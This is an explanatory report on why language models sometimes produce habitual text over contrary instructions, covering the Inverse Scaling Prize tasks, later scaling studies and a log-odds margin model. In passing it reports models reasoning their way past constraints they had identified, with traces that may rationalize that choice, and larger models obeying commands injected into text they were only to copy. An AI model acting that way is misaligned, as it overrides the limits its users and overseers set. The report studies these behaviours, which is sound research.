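# Why instruction following can lose to strongly learned priors as models improve

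## What does it mean for a learned prior to beat an instruction?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and developers then train it further to do what users ask. The two kinds of training usually favour the same output, but they conflict when a user asks for something that is very unlikely in ordinary writing, such as copying a misspelled word without correcting it or giving a well-known saying a new ending. Models then sometimes produce the usual text instead of the requested text. Some early experiments found that larger models failed this way more often, while several from 2025 and 2026 found that they failed less often. Psychologists study a similar conflict in people as part of inhibitory control, the ability to withhold a habitual response or ignore a distraction in favour of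 a goal.

One example is Memo Trap, a set of 936 test items that Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) includes an item that asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The two possible answers are "heavy" and "fonder". Crowd workers who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answers every time. A model gets this item wrong if it gives "fonder" the higher probability, even though the item is easy and the required word is already in the prompt.

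"Fonder" could still satisfy the request if it began a longer, altered quote that ends in "heavy", such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this small loophole and suggest putting a full stop after each option.

### Where the probability of "fonder" comes from

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the next steps. In each of several dozen layers, the network computes an internal state for every token position. Through a mechanism called attention, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The state at the last position, after the final layer, determines the probabilities for the next token. In the quote item, the last position is "grow", so the request for "heavy" and the familiar wording can affect the answer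 only through the final state at that position.

The weights, the numbers that govern this computation, come mostly from pretraining. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a large corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The saying "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" nearly always appears with the same last word, so the pretrained model assigns "fonder" a high probability. The model's prior is this preference before the current instruction has any influence.

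How often a subject appears in a model's training text seems to affect how firmly the prior holds. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) looked closely at one model and found that statements in the prompt changed its answers less when the question concerned people or places common in its training text. In their example, a prompt states that Harry Potter hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly the two are. One would expect the rivalry in the books to influence the answer. If the prompt states instead that Susie hugged Alia, the training text contains no rivalry to compete with it.

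A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text, and it treats a request as more text to continue. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives an example in which the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked student, and produced another question about what Clara should do. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in further stages developers train it towards the answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

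The prior includes conventions reinforced by post-training as well as anything left over from pretraining. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) points out that post-training examples seldom ask for deliberate typing errors or intentionally wrong answers. A user who wants either is therefore working against a convention that post-training has reinforced.

An instruction in the prompt changes a model's output probabilities by changing its internal states as it processes that prompt, without changing its weights. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, measured the effect by running Memo Trap items with and without the request for a particular ending. They kept only the items that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, completed in the familiar way without the request. When the request was restored, the model still gave only the familiar ending on about 67% of these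 items and only the instructed ending on about 30%. The remaining outputs contained both endings or neither. Because the selected items were all ones the model completed in the familiar way by default, 67% is probably higher than the failure rate on Memo Trap as a whole.

### Prior strength and margin

To measure how close a model came to giving the other answer on each item, we need the probabilities of both answers, because percentages of items give little information about this. A few invented numbers can show the arithmetic.

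Suppose that without any request about the ending, a model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.90 and "heavy" a probability of 0.001. "Fonder" is then 900 times as probable as "heavy", and the natural logarithm of 900 is 6.8. This number is the prior strength, which is the log-odds of the habitual answer over the instructed one when the prompt contains no contrary instruction. A contrary instruction is one that the model can follow correctly only by giving an answer other than the habitual one.

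Now add the request for "heavy", and suppose that the probabilities become 0.60 for "fonder" and 0.30 for "heavy". The margin is the log-probability of the instructed answer minus that of the habitual answer, here ln 0.30 − ln 0.60, or −0.7. The instruction wins when the margin is positive. It has lost in this case, but it has hardly been idle, since "heavy" has gone from 900 times less probable than "fonder" to half as probable. In general:

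margin = shift produced by the instruction − prior strength

Here the margin is 6.1 − 6.8 = −0.7. For a less famous saying, whose usual ending is only 100 times as probable as the requested one, the prior strength is 4.6, and the same shift gives a margin of +1.5. So a model can fail because the prior is strong or because the instruction has little effect, and we can't tell which from the margin alone. The instructed answer can still appear when the margin is negative. With a margin of −0.7, a program that always takes the most probable token would print "fonder" every time, but one that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities would print "heavy" in a third of the cases where it printed one of these two words.

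*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) already uses this kind of measure. It takes the difference between the log-probabilities of two locations, such as "box" and "basket", to test 41 models on stories in which a character holds a false belief. Du and colleagues instead use the persuasion score, which measures how far a piece of context moves the whole distribution of answers (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without it). This score is useful for testing whether context matters, but it doesn't show which answers the context made more likely. An instruction that only replaced "fonder" with "stronger" would get a high persuasion score without making "heavy" any more likely.

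*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports measurements for a related kind of instruction, one that forbids a word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The instruction failed more often when the prior was stronger. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. However, individual prompts varied widely around this trend. Among prompts in the 0.8-or-more group, the average probability of the forbidden word fell only from 0.94 to 0.86 where the instruction failed, but from 0.93 to 0.22 where it succeeded. In log-odds against all other answers, those averages imply a shift of roughly 0.9 in the failures and 3.9 in the successes. Rana notes that part of this gap comes from how failures are counted,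 because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word remains probable enough to appear. Still, the results show fairly clearly that an instruction can shift similar priors by very different amounts.

### Four meanings of "improve"

As models improve, they may get better or worse at following an instruction that conflicts with a learned prior, depending on what has improved. A developer can give the network more parameters (the adjustable weights), train it on more text, put it through more post-training, or have it reason more before answering, as reasoning models do by writing out intermediate steps.

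The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, has examples of all four. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The developers pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and released intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can test the same network after different amounts of text. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and reported results for each stage. The Think versions write a reasoning trace before they answer, while the Instruct versions answer directly.

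The four are hard to separate in practice. By a larger model, McKenzie and colleagues mean one trained with more compute, which can come from more parameters or more text. Even the Olmo 3 base models were deliberately trained on instruction data and reasoning traces in a late phase. The Think and Instruct versions also had different post-training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

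Comparisons across generations are even harder to interpret. On IFEval, a benchmark of explicit requirements such as format and length, the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 85.8 and 93.8, respectively. Parameter count cannot explain this improvement in instruction following, but the training text, post-training and reasoning all changed together. Following a required format also need not mean overriding a strong prior.

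### The Stroop task

The best-known human version of this conflict is the Stroop task. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had 100 students name colours aloud as quickly as they could. They took an average of 63.3 seconds for 100 solid squares and 110.3 seconds, or 74% longer, for 100 words printed in a different colour from the one they named. The usual explanation, summarised in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, is that people have had more practice at reading words than at naming colours, so the word comes to mind first. *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict* (Hershman, Keha and colleagues, 2026) describes three conditions in the modern task. Habit and instruction lead to the same answer on a congruent trial, such as "BLUE" in blue ink, and to different answers on an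 incongruent trial, such as "RED" in blue ink. A neutral trial, such as a patch of colour, involves no relevant habit. People are typically fastest on congruent trials and slowest on incongruent ones. Interference is the loss on incongruent trials compared with neutral or congruent ones.

The quote item can take all three forms. Asking the model to end the saying with "heavy" makes an incongruent trial, and asking for "fonder" makes a congruent one. For a neutral trial, one could ask for "heavy" after an opening with no customary ending, such as "The gardener's boots were". Interference is the drop in accuracy, or in the probability of the requested word, from the neutral version to the incongruent one. If a model did equally badly on both, the saying would not be the cause.

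### Other reasons for a wrong answer

A wrong answer on an incongruent trial can have causes other than a prior overriding the instruction. The model may not have understood the instruction, may lack the skill to carry it out, or may be declining on purpose. Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails the test because of anxiety, and argues that researchers rarely consider that a language model might also fail despite having the underlying capacity.

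A model that misunderstands an instruction can give the same answer as one that understands it but follows its prior. McKenzie and colleagues describe a question that asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Larger models tend towards "dog", apparently because they miss the negation. One check is whether the instruction changed the probabilities. Rana argues that poor comprehension cannot fully explain why models use forbidden words, since even in failures with a strong prior the instruction usually lowers the word's probability somewhat. But in 27% of all failures the instruction *raised* it, so naming a forbidden word can also make the model more likely to use it. A shift in the right direction doesn't prove comprehension either, because including "heavy" in a prompt may make "heavy" more likely, whatever the sentence around it means.

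Laubrock trained simple classifiers on models' internal states, and they classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly. This held even for base models that made poor use of that information in their own answers, so a wrong answer from those models did not mean that the information was missing.

Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for failure on the quote item, which requires one word that the prompt supplies. It is more plausible when a model is asked to write the saying backwards, letter by letter, and writes it forwards. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates lack of skill from failure to follow the instruction by giving small models familiar tasks with instructions that conflict with the usual goal, then scoring the outputs against the *original* correct answers. A model that gets those right can evidently do the task and is doing it as usual,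 against the instruction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even a base model that can't answer in the required format may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions.

Lou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can have a skill and not use it. They steered Llama by adding a fixed vector to its internal state at a single layer. They derived the vector from factual conflicts, such as a passage that says the capital of France is Lyon. Steering raised the share of instructed endings on Memo Trap from 30% to 53% without changing the weights, so the model could evidently produce many of the endings it had failed to give. It remains unclear whether the model could also produce the endings that steering did not fix.

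Declining on purpose is the hardest of the three to separate from losing to a prior. A model might refuse to misstate the dose of a medicine, or reply that the saying really ends in "fonder". A test that compares only two fixed answers cannot detect a refusal. If the model writes out its reasoning, that text can help separate the two. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes reasoning traces that miss or misstate an instruction, traces that resolve a conflict between instructions wrongly, and traces that get everything right but are followed by a response that does not comply. A model that settles on "heavy" in its reasoning and then answers "fonder" seems to have lost to the prior, while one that argues for keeping the original wording seems to have declined.

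It is not always clear whether a model overrode an instruction because of a learned prior or because it reasoned its way to that decision. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines when AI agents should refrain from acting, reports cases in which a model correctly identified a constraint and then reasoned its way past it. It also finds that models generally default to carrying out some version of a request when they should have raised a doubt, so the argument in the trace may be a rationalization of that default. Refusals are learned behaviour too. The main difference between refusing to misstate a dose and completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when the user asked for another word is that developers meant the refusal to override the user's instruction.

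## Do larger models obey contrary instructions less often?

The claim that larger models obey contrary instructions less often comes mainly from the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize, where it held on the contest's tasks for nearly every model family the organisers tested. Most later experiments suggest the opposite. In a 2026 test of one model family, for example, the failure rate on reading questions fell from 96% in the smallest model to 4% in the largest. The main exception is tasks that give a familiar word or symbol a new meaning, on which larger models still did worse in a 2025 experiment.

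### The contest

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task falls as models get larger or train with more compute. It is unusual because models get predictably better at predicting text as they grow, and most other abilities improve with it. McKenzie and colleagues, who organised the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected exceptions because predicting what people write differs from doing what a user asks. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test items, the results of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on them, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave eleven a third prize of $5,000 each. They awarded no second or grand prize, mainly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in real use.

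Entrants could see GPT-3's results, so they could have ended up with items that only GPT-3 got wrong. The organisers therefore also tested models that entrants couldn't access: a series from Anthropic with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher (up to 280 billion) and Chinchilla (up to 70 billion). Together with the public GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT models, these covered more than five orders of magnitude of training compute.

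These were all base models, but the organisers added a few tuned series for comparison. OpenAI's FeedME models were trained to imitate model outputs that human raters scored highly. Anthropic's RLHF models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training.

Someone could easily fake inverse scaling by marking wrong answers as right, so crowd workers answered a sample of at least 50 items from each winning task. Their answers matched the intended ones on every sampled item in the tasks discussed here, and on at least 98% in the others.

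In ten of the eleven tasks, as with the quote item, the scoring program only checked whether the intended answer was more probable than one fixed alternative. The models did not write anything. Accuracy is the share of items on which the margin is positive, and guessing gives 50%.

The results from the private models make it unlikely that the winning tasks exploited a quirk of GPT-3. But the organisers chose these eleven tasks because performance fell with scale. The results therefore show that such tasks exist and that the trend carries over between model families, but not how common the trend is among contrary instructions in general.

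### Copied errors, altered quotes and redefined symbols

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on four of the Inverse Scaling Prize's winning tasks to a strong prior, because larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in pretraining. In one of the four, Prompt Injection, the learned habit that causes errors is obeying commands. Larger models were more likely to follow a command inside a sentence that they were only supposed to copy or capitalise.

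The Resisting Correction task has 7,344 items. Each prompt tells the model to repeat its input, shows a few sentences copied exactly, and then gives a sentence containing an error. One item misspells "priors" as "prios", and the correct answer is the misspelling. Another asks the model to repeat "All that glisters is not glib", with "glib" and "gold" as the options. Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy recovered somewhat among the largest OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla models, but Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model was more accurate than its smallest.

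The fall was steeper in the FeedME and RLHF series. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, since developers tune models to follow instructions. If post-training reinforces a convention against typing errors, a tuned model would have more to overcome on this task than a base model. Anthropic had also tuned its RLHF models on dialogues, and the organisers gave them the prompts without that format, which may have affected their scores.

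On Memo Trap, the task with the quote that must end in "heavy", most model series got worse with every increase in size. OPT and PaLM, a Google family, improved slightly at the largest sizes, but both still scored above chance at their smallest size and below it at their largest. McKenzie and colleagues later received results for GPT-4 and an early tuned version of it. Both scored below chance, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. A model that had never seen the sayings would get about half of the items right, so a score below 50% suggests that knowing the sayings made a model more likely to choose the familiar ending over the requested one.

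Each of the 1,244 items in Redefine gives a symbol a new meaning, followed by a simple question about it. If the prompt redefines π as 462, the correct first digit is 4, but the habitual answer is 3. The results are noisy, but in every model series the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, while the largest scored at or below chance in more than half of them.

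Another Redefine item tells the model to view a number as text, without computing anything, and asks for the first digit of "50+47". The right answer is 5 and the habitual one is 9, because the sum is 97. A very small model that can't add has no reason to favour 9, and the 5 is already in the prompt, so it may get the item right without following the instruction. A high score among the smallest models can therefore mean that they lack the prior, in which case the later fall in the curve partly reflects larger models' ability to add.

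*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports that larger models also did worse on a similar test in Python. The code first swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that `len` prints its input and `print` returns a length. The model then has to prefer code that respects the swap over code that uses the names in the ordinary way. The test items come from real code on GitHub, so the version that ignores the swap is what a programmer originally wrote.

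### PaLM with 540 billion parameters

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested PaLM on the eleven tasks, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM model has twice as many parameters as the largest Gopher model and was trained with four to five times as much compute as any model in the contest.

With this model included, only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, meaning performance fell and then rose with scale, and one improved throughout. Of the four strong-prior tasks, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap became U-shaped, while Redefine and Prompt Injection still showed inverse scaling. The table gives percent accuracy for the three tasks scored by accuracy.

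| PaLM model | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (billion tokens) | 40 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

The term "U-shaped" overstates the recovery on the first two tasks, because the largest model still does worse on them than the smallest, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. On Memo Trap it chose the familiar ending on about 60% of items, so its accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues accept that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a task is solved. Their main point is that a falling curve may turn around just beyond the largest model tested. They suggest that this happens when mid-sized models can do an easier competing task, such as reciting the quote, and larger ones learn to ignore it.

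Differences in training text complicate the comparison. The 1B model trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the other three trained on 780 billion, so the step from 1B to 8B multiplies the parameters by eight and the text by almost twenty. On Resisting Correction, accuracy falls only at that step. Among the three models that trained on the same amount of text, it rises with size, from 72.8% to 82.7%. Accuracy on Memo Trap dips slightly between 8B and 62B and then improves. Redefine is the only task on which accuracy keeps falling as the models get larger.

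McKenzie and colleagues measure size by training compute, so they can reasonably call all of this inverse scaling. But the PaLM results suggest that having more parameters makes a model less obedient on Redefine and not on Resisting Correction, and they give little evidence either way on Memo Trap.

### Flipped labels

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave models worked examples, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and asked for the label of a new one. Then they flipped the labels in the examples, so that glowing reviews were labeled "negative". The prompt doesn't state the new rule, so the model has to infer it from 16 examples of each class and apply it despite what "positive" and "negative" ordinarily mean.

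The scoring still uses the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the prompt. If a model gets 90% right with ordinary labels and follows the flipped labels perfectly, its score should fall to 10%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over several datasets, and one PaLM model fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors.

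The GPT-3 models fit this conclusion less well. With all the labels flipped, their performance dropped to chance but no further, even at 175 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues respond by classing every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behave alike, which makes the claim about size somewhat circular when comparing different model families. The comparison within PaLM is cleaner because the three models tested had the same training data.

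A second experiment helps to explain why small models fail. Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning, so these items work like neutral trials. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8B and 62B PaLM models were close to chance and only the 540B model did well. So small models have trouble learning *any* new labelling from examples. Their failure on flipped labels is at least partly a lack of this skill, and Memo Trap requires no comparable skill.

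More recent small models have the same difficulty. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, with flipped labels, they gave the label the examples called for on 51.6% of items in one set of film reviews and 52.6% in another, roughly what guessing would produce. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but any model would score zero with two labels, because an answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one.

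### Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

The most direct recent test of the effect of model size is in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. Farajidizaji and Raina tested five post-trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which share an architecture and tuning recipe, with reasoning mode switched off. Each model received the same questions under a usual instruction and a contrary one. The contrary instruction asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum.

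A model can avoid the right answer simply because it doesn't know it. To exclude such cases, the experimenters define an Instruction-Following Failure Rate that looks only at questions the model answers correctly under the usual instruction:

failure rate = questions answered with the original correct answer under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the usual instruction

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it still chooses the right option on 60 of those 80 when asked to answer incorrectly, its failure rate is 75%. The table shows the published rates, averaged over three wordings of each instruction and rounded to whole percentages.

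| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Choose an incorrect option* | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 96 | 98 | 81 | 25 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80 | 92 | 36 | 20 | 1 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 71 | 84 | 31 | 16 | 1 |
| *Give the opposite sentiment* | | | | | |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal texts) | 96 | 90 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 94 | 84 | 37 | 50 | 9 |
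| FinancialPhraseBank (news) | 98 | 94 | 33 | 57 | 2 |
| *Double the answer* | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 61 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 60 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| MultiArith | 61 | 22 | 20 | 5 | 18 |

On all nine datasets, the largest model fails far less often than the smallest. Choosing at random among the permitted answers would fail 25% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 50% of the time on sentiment. The 27B model is well below both rates, so it must be using the instruction. The two smallest models are far above both and mostly do the task as usual. Larger models also got more of the ordinary multiple-choice and arithmetic questions right, so their better obedience can't come from knowing the answers less well. The published figures don't include log-odds, so we don't know whether the priors stayed the same while the instruction's effect grew, or both grew and the instruction's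 effect grew faster.

The fall is uneven, though. On all three multiple-choice sets the 2B model did worse than the 0.8B model, and on two of the sentiment sets the 9B model did worse than the 4B model. The wording of the instruction explains at least some of this. On the financial news, the 9B model averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across only three wordings, so it must have obeyed one wording almost every time and ignored another on most items. A study that used a single wording could have reported almost any trend between 4B and 9B.

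Farajidizaji and Raina stress one exception, MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems. The 27B model solved 97% of them under the usual instruction, compared with 78% for the 9B model, but its failure rate was higher, at 18% compared with 5%. In about 30 problems, it gave the original answer when the prompt asked for double. This shows that a model can get better at a task but worse at departing from it when told to. The exception is fairly weak, because the 27B model's failure rate again varied a good deal between wordings and the other two arithmetic sets show no effect as large.

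The arithmetic results also need care because the failure rate counts only responses that repeat the original answer. A model that tries to double 24 and writes 46 has not followed the instruction correctly, but its response isn't counted as a failure. Multiple choice doesn't have this problem because any other option satisfies the request. In arithmetic, the rate can understate failures by the smaller models, which make more mistakes. The 2B model's 22% on MultiArith is particularly uninformative because that model originally solved only about 11 of the 180 problems.

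### Newer versions of the Prize tasks

The Qwen3.5 experiment included none of the Prize tasks. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) has the most similar recent task to Redefine. It assigns new values to well-known physical constants and units of measurement, then asks questions that depend on them. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changes to the prompting strategy and answer format affected the results, but none stopped the models from falling back on the memorised values.

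Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of the original Prize tasks on three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long each model reasoned, so the results don't show the effect of model size. On Resisting Correction, all three models did better when they reasoned for longer. Performance on Redefine was stable or improved. On Memo Trap, both OpenAI models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. The improvements imply that, several years after the contest, these models still got some items wrong when they reasoned less.

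### Why the studies disagree

The forced choice between fixed answers doesn't explain the main disagreement, although a model might behave differently if it could write freely. The Prize and six of the nine Qwen3.5 datasets both compare the probabilities of fixed answers, yet their trends run in opposite directions. Memo Trap failures also occurred when Lou and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write its own endings.

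Post-training may explain the difference better, but its effect is inconsistent. Most of the Prize models were base models, while all the Qwen3.5 models had post-training. Yet the tuned models in the Prize did worse than the base models on Resisting Correction. Lu and colleagues found something similar with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. No size of Flan-PaLM scored below chance on flipped labels, although base PaLM did. But text-davinci-002, also a tuned model, followed flipped labels very well.

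The content of the tuning seems to matter more than whether a model was tuned at all. Flan-PaLM's training used labels with their ordinary meanings, which rewards a model for relying on those meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tested tuning that makes a model treat the labels in its prompt as arbitrary symbols. This restored much of the lost ability to follow flipped labels at every model size, even though the tuning data contained no flipped labels. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only post-trained models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from 0.8B to 27B was already present after pretraining. Larger models may also benefit more from the same post-training.

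The range of model sizes also matters. Anthropic's smallest model in the Prize had 13 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the smallest Qwen3.5 model. If the smallest models in a series are too weak to have learned the habit, scores can start high and then fall as the models get larger. Qwen3.5-0.8B already gives the right answer on 96% of the reading questions it knows when the prompt asks for a wrong one, so larger models could hardly do worse. The two experiments may therefore show different parts of the same U-shaped curve. But GPT-4 scored below chance on Memo Trap despite being the strongest model in that comparison, so passing a size threshold can't be the whole explanation.

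The kind of prior probably explains much of the remaining difference in results. To choose an incorrect option reliably, a model has to know which option is correct, so the knowledge behind the habit also helps it follow the instruction. The failure rate removes part of this advantage by excluding questions the model gets wrong, but a model that is surer of the right answer can still avoid that answer more easily. By contrast, knowing how the saying ends doesn't help a model end it with "heavy", and knowing the usual value of π doesn't help it use a new one. The evidence for inverse scaling has held up best on redefinition tasks, both in tests of the Prize models and PaLM and in the experiments with swapped Python functions and altered physical constants.

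## How can the same competition produce falling, U-shaped and rising curves?

The same competition between instruction and prior can produce both falling and rising curves. The instruction's effect and the prior's strength may both grow with model size, and the shape of the curve depends on which grows faster at each size.

### The two-term model

Let I be the shift in log-odds that the instruction produces and P the prior strength, so that the margin is I − P. If we count only the instructed and habitual answers, the margin gives the chance of the instructed one:

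probability of the instructed answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(I − P))

The probability of obeying is 50% when the instruction term, I, equals the prior term, P. It falls with scale only where P grows faster than I, so a larger model can have a much stronger prior and still obey more often.

The values in this table are invented.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, I | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
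| Prior strength, P | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Margin, I − P | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of the instructed answer | 62% | 27% | 73% |

The prior strengthens by 2 at each step, while the instruction's effect grows by 0.5 and then by 4. Testing only the small and medium models would show inverse scaling, and testing only the medium and large ones would show improvement.

The margin can also rise a lot while the percentage barely changes. If the margin rises from −6 to −4, the probability of the instructed answer only goes from 0.2% to 1.8%. Most of the Prize tasks use a score that counts items with a positive margin, and that score would not change at all.

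The model doesn't predict which term will grow faster. McKenzie and colleagues thought either was possible on the strong-prior tasks. Larger language models might learn when to pay more attention to the prompt, which would raise I, or they might reproduce their pretraining text more faithfully, which would raise P.

### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues attribute U-shaped curves to an easier competing task, which they call the distractor task. On Redefine, the distractor is to use a symbol's common meaning, and on Resisting Correction it is to write the most likely continuation. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the true task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it. In the two-term model, this could mean that P rises early because the distractor is easier, and I catches up later.

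Wei and colleagues call this a "speculative hypothesis". They did not measure how well models do the distractor task alone, and they argue that such a test would be imperfect because the two tasks can help each other as well as compete. Their own results also don't fit it very well, because the smallest PaLM model scored far above chance on Resisting Correction and could apparently already copy text.

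Large models can do the true task better than their ordinary scores suggest. When the prompt began with one solved item from the same task, the largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 44% to 69% on Redefine and from 40% to 58% on Memo Trap. The solved item didn't change the model's weights, so they still encoded the usual value of π and the usual endings of the sayings. The smallest model gained about one percentage point on Memo Trap and lost almost seven on Redefine.

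Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, measured the component skills separately for NeQA, the Prize task with the question about what a beagle is not. They propose that a model needs to know the answer to the ordinary question and to notice the negation. Let a be its accuracy on the ordinary questions and s the probability that it treats a negated question differently. Then:

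accuracy on negated questions = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The first term covers questions where the model knows the ordinary answer and correctly avoids it. The second covers questions where it has the ordinary answer wrong and also misses the negation, so the two errors cancel. With invented values, a model that guesses on ordinary questions (a = 0.5) gets 50% whatever s is. With a = 0.8 and s = 0.1, accuracy drops to 26%, and with a = 0.95 and s = 0.9 it rises to 86%. Zhang and colleagues found that a grows fairly steadily with scale, while s stays near zero and then rises suddenly. The curve falls if that jump comes after the largest model tested, is U-shaped if it comes in the middle of the range, and rises if it comes before the smallest.

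The formula predicts the direction of change better than it predicts the scores. In one GPT-3 series, the davinci model answered 88% of the ordinary questions correctly but scored only 51% at telling them from negated ones, where guessing gives 50%. A later version scored 94% and 95% on the same two tests. From these figures, the formula predicts that accuracy on negated questions will rise from about 14% to 85%, but it rose from 31% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the analysis to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact performance.

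They also changed the curve's shape by changing only the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film-review sentences, a small share of them negated, then tested the models on negated sentences. After one pass through the data, the curve fell when 0.01% of the training sentences were negated, was U-shaped at 0.1% and rose at 1%.

In this explanation, medium-sized models fail because they miss the word "not". In the two-term model, they can register an instruction and still follow the prior. Both explanations produce a U-shaped curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone which is happening.

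### Adding evidence or switching off the habit

So far we have assumed that the prior always opposes the instruction at full strength. But an instruction might instead switch the prior off, so that a strong prior is no harder to overcome than a weak one. We can tell these possibilities apart by comparing items with different prior strengths, each with its own neutral control.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) tests this competition with a prompt that defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest" and the habitual one is "hospital". A neutral control gives the same definition to a word with only weak associations, such as "class". Interference is the margin of "forest" over "hospital" in the neutral prompt minus the same margin in the incongruent "doctor" prompt.

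In the neutral prompt there is no habit to overcome, so the margin is I. If the instruction only adds evidence, the incongruent margin is I − P:

interference = I − (I − P) = P

Each extra unit of prior strength then costs one unit of margin, and a plot of interference against P has a slope of 1. If the instruction switches the habit off, the incongruent margin is also I:

interference = I − I = 0

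An extra unit of prior strength now has no effect, so the slope is 0. The next table shows both cases for two invented items with I = 5, and a third case in which the instruction halves the habit.

| | Margin when P = 2 | Margin when P = 6 | Slope of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 5 | 5 | – |
| Instruction only adds evidence | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Instruction halves the habit | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
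| Instruction switches the habit off | 5 | 5 | 0 |

These predictions depend on several assumptions. The instruction must add the same I in both prompts, or any difference must be unrelated to P. If words with strong associations were also easier to redefine for some other reason, the slope would be too low. The neutral word must not favour either answer. P must also be the same with the instruction present as when we measure it without the instruction. Random error in measuring P flattens the slope, which makes an instruction that only adds evidence look more like a switch.

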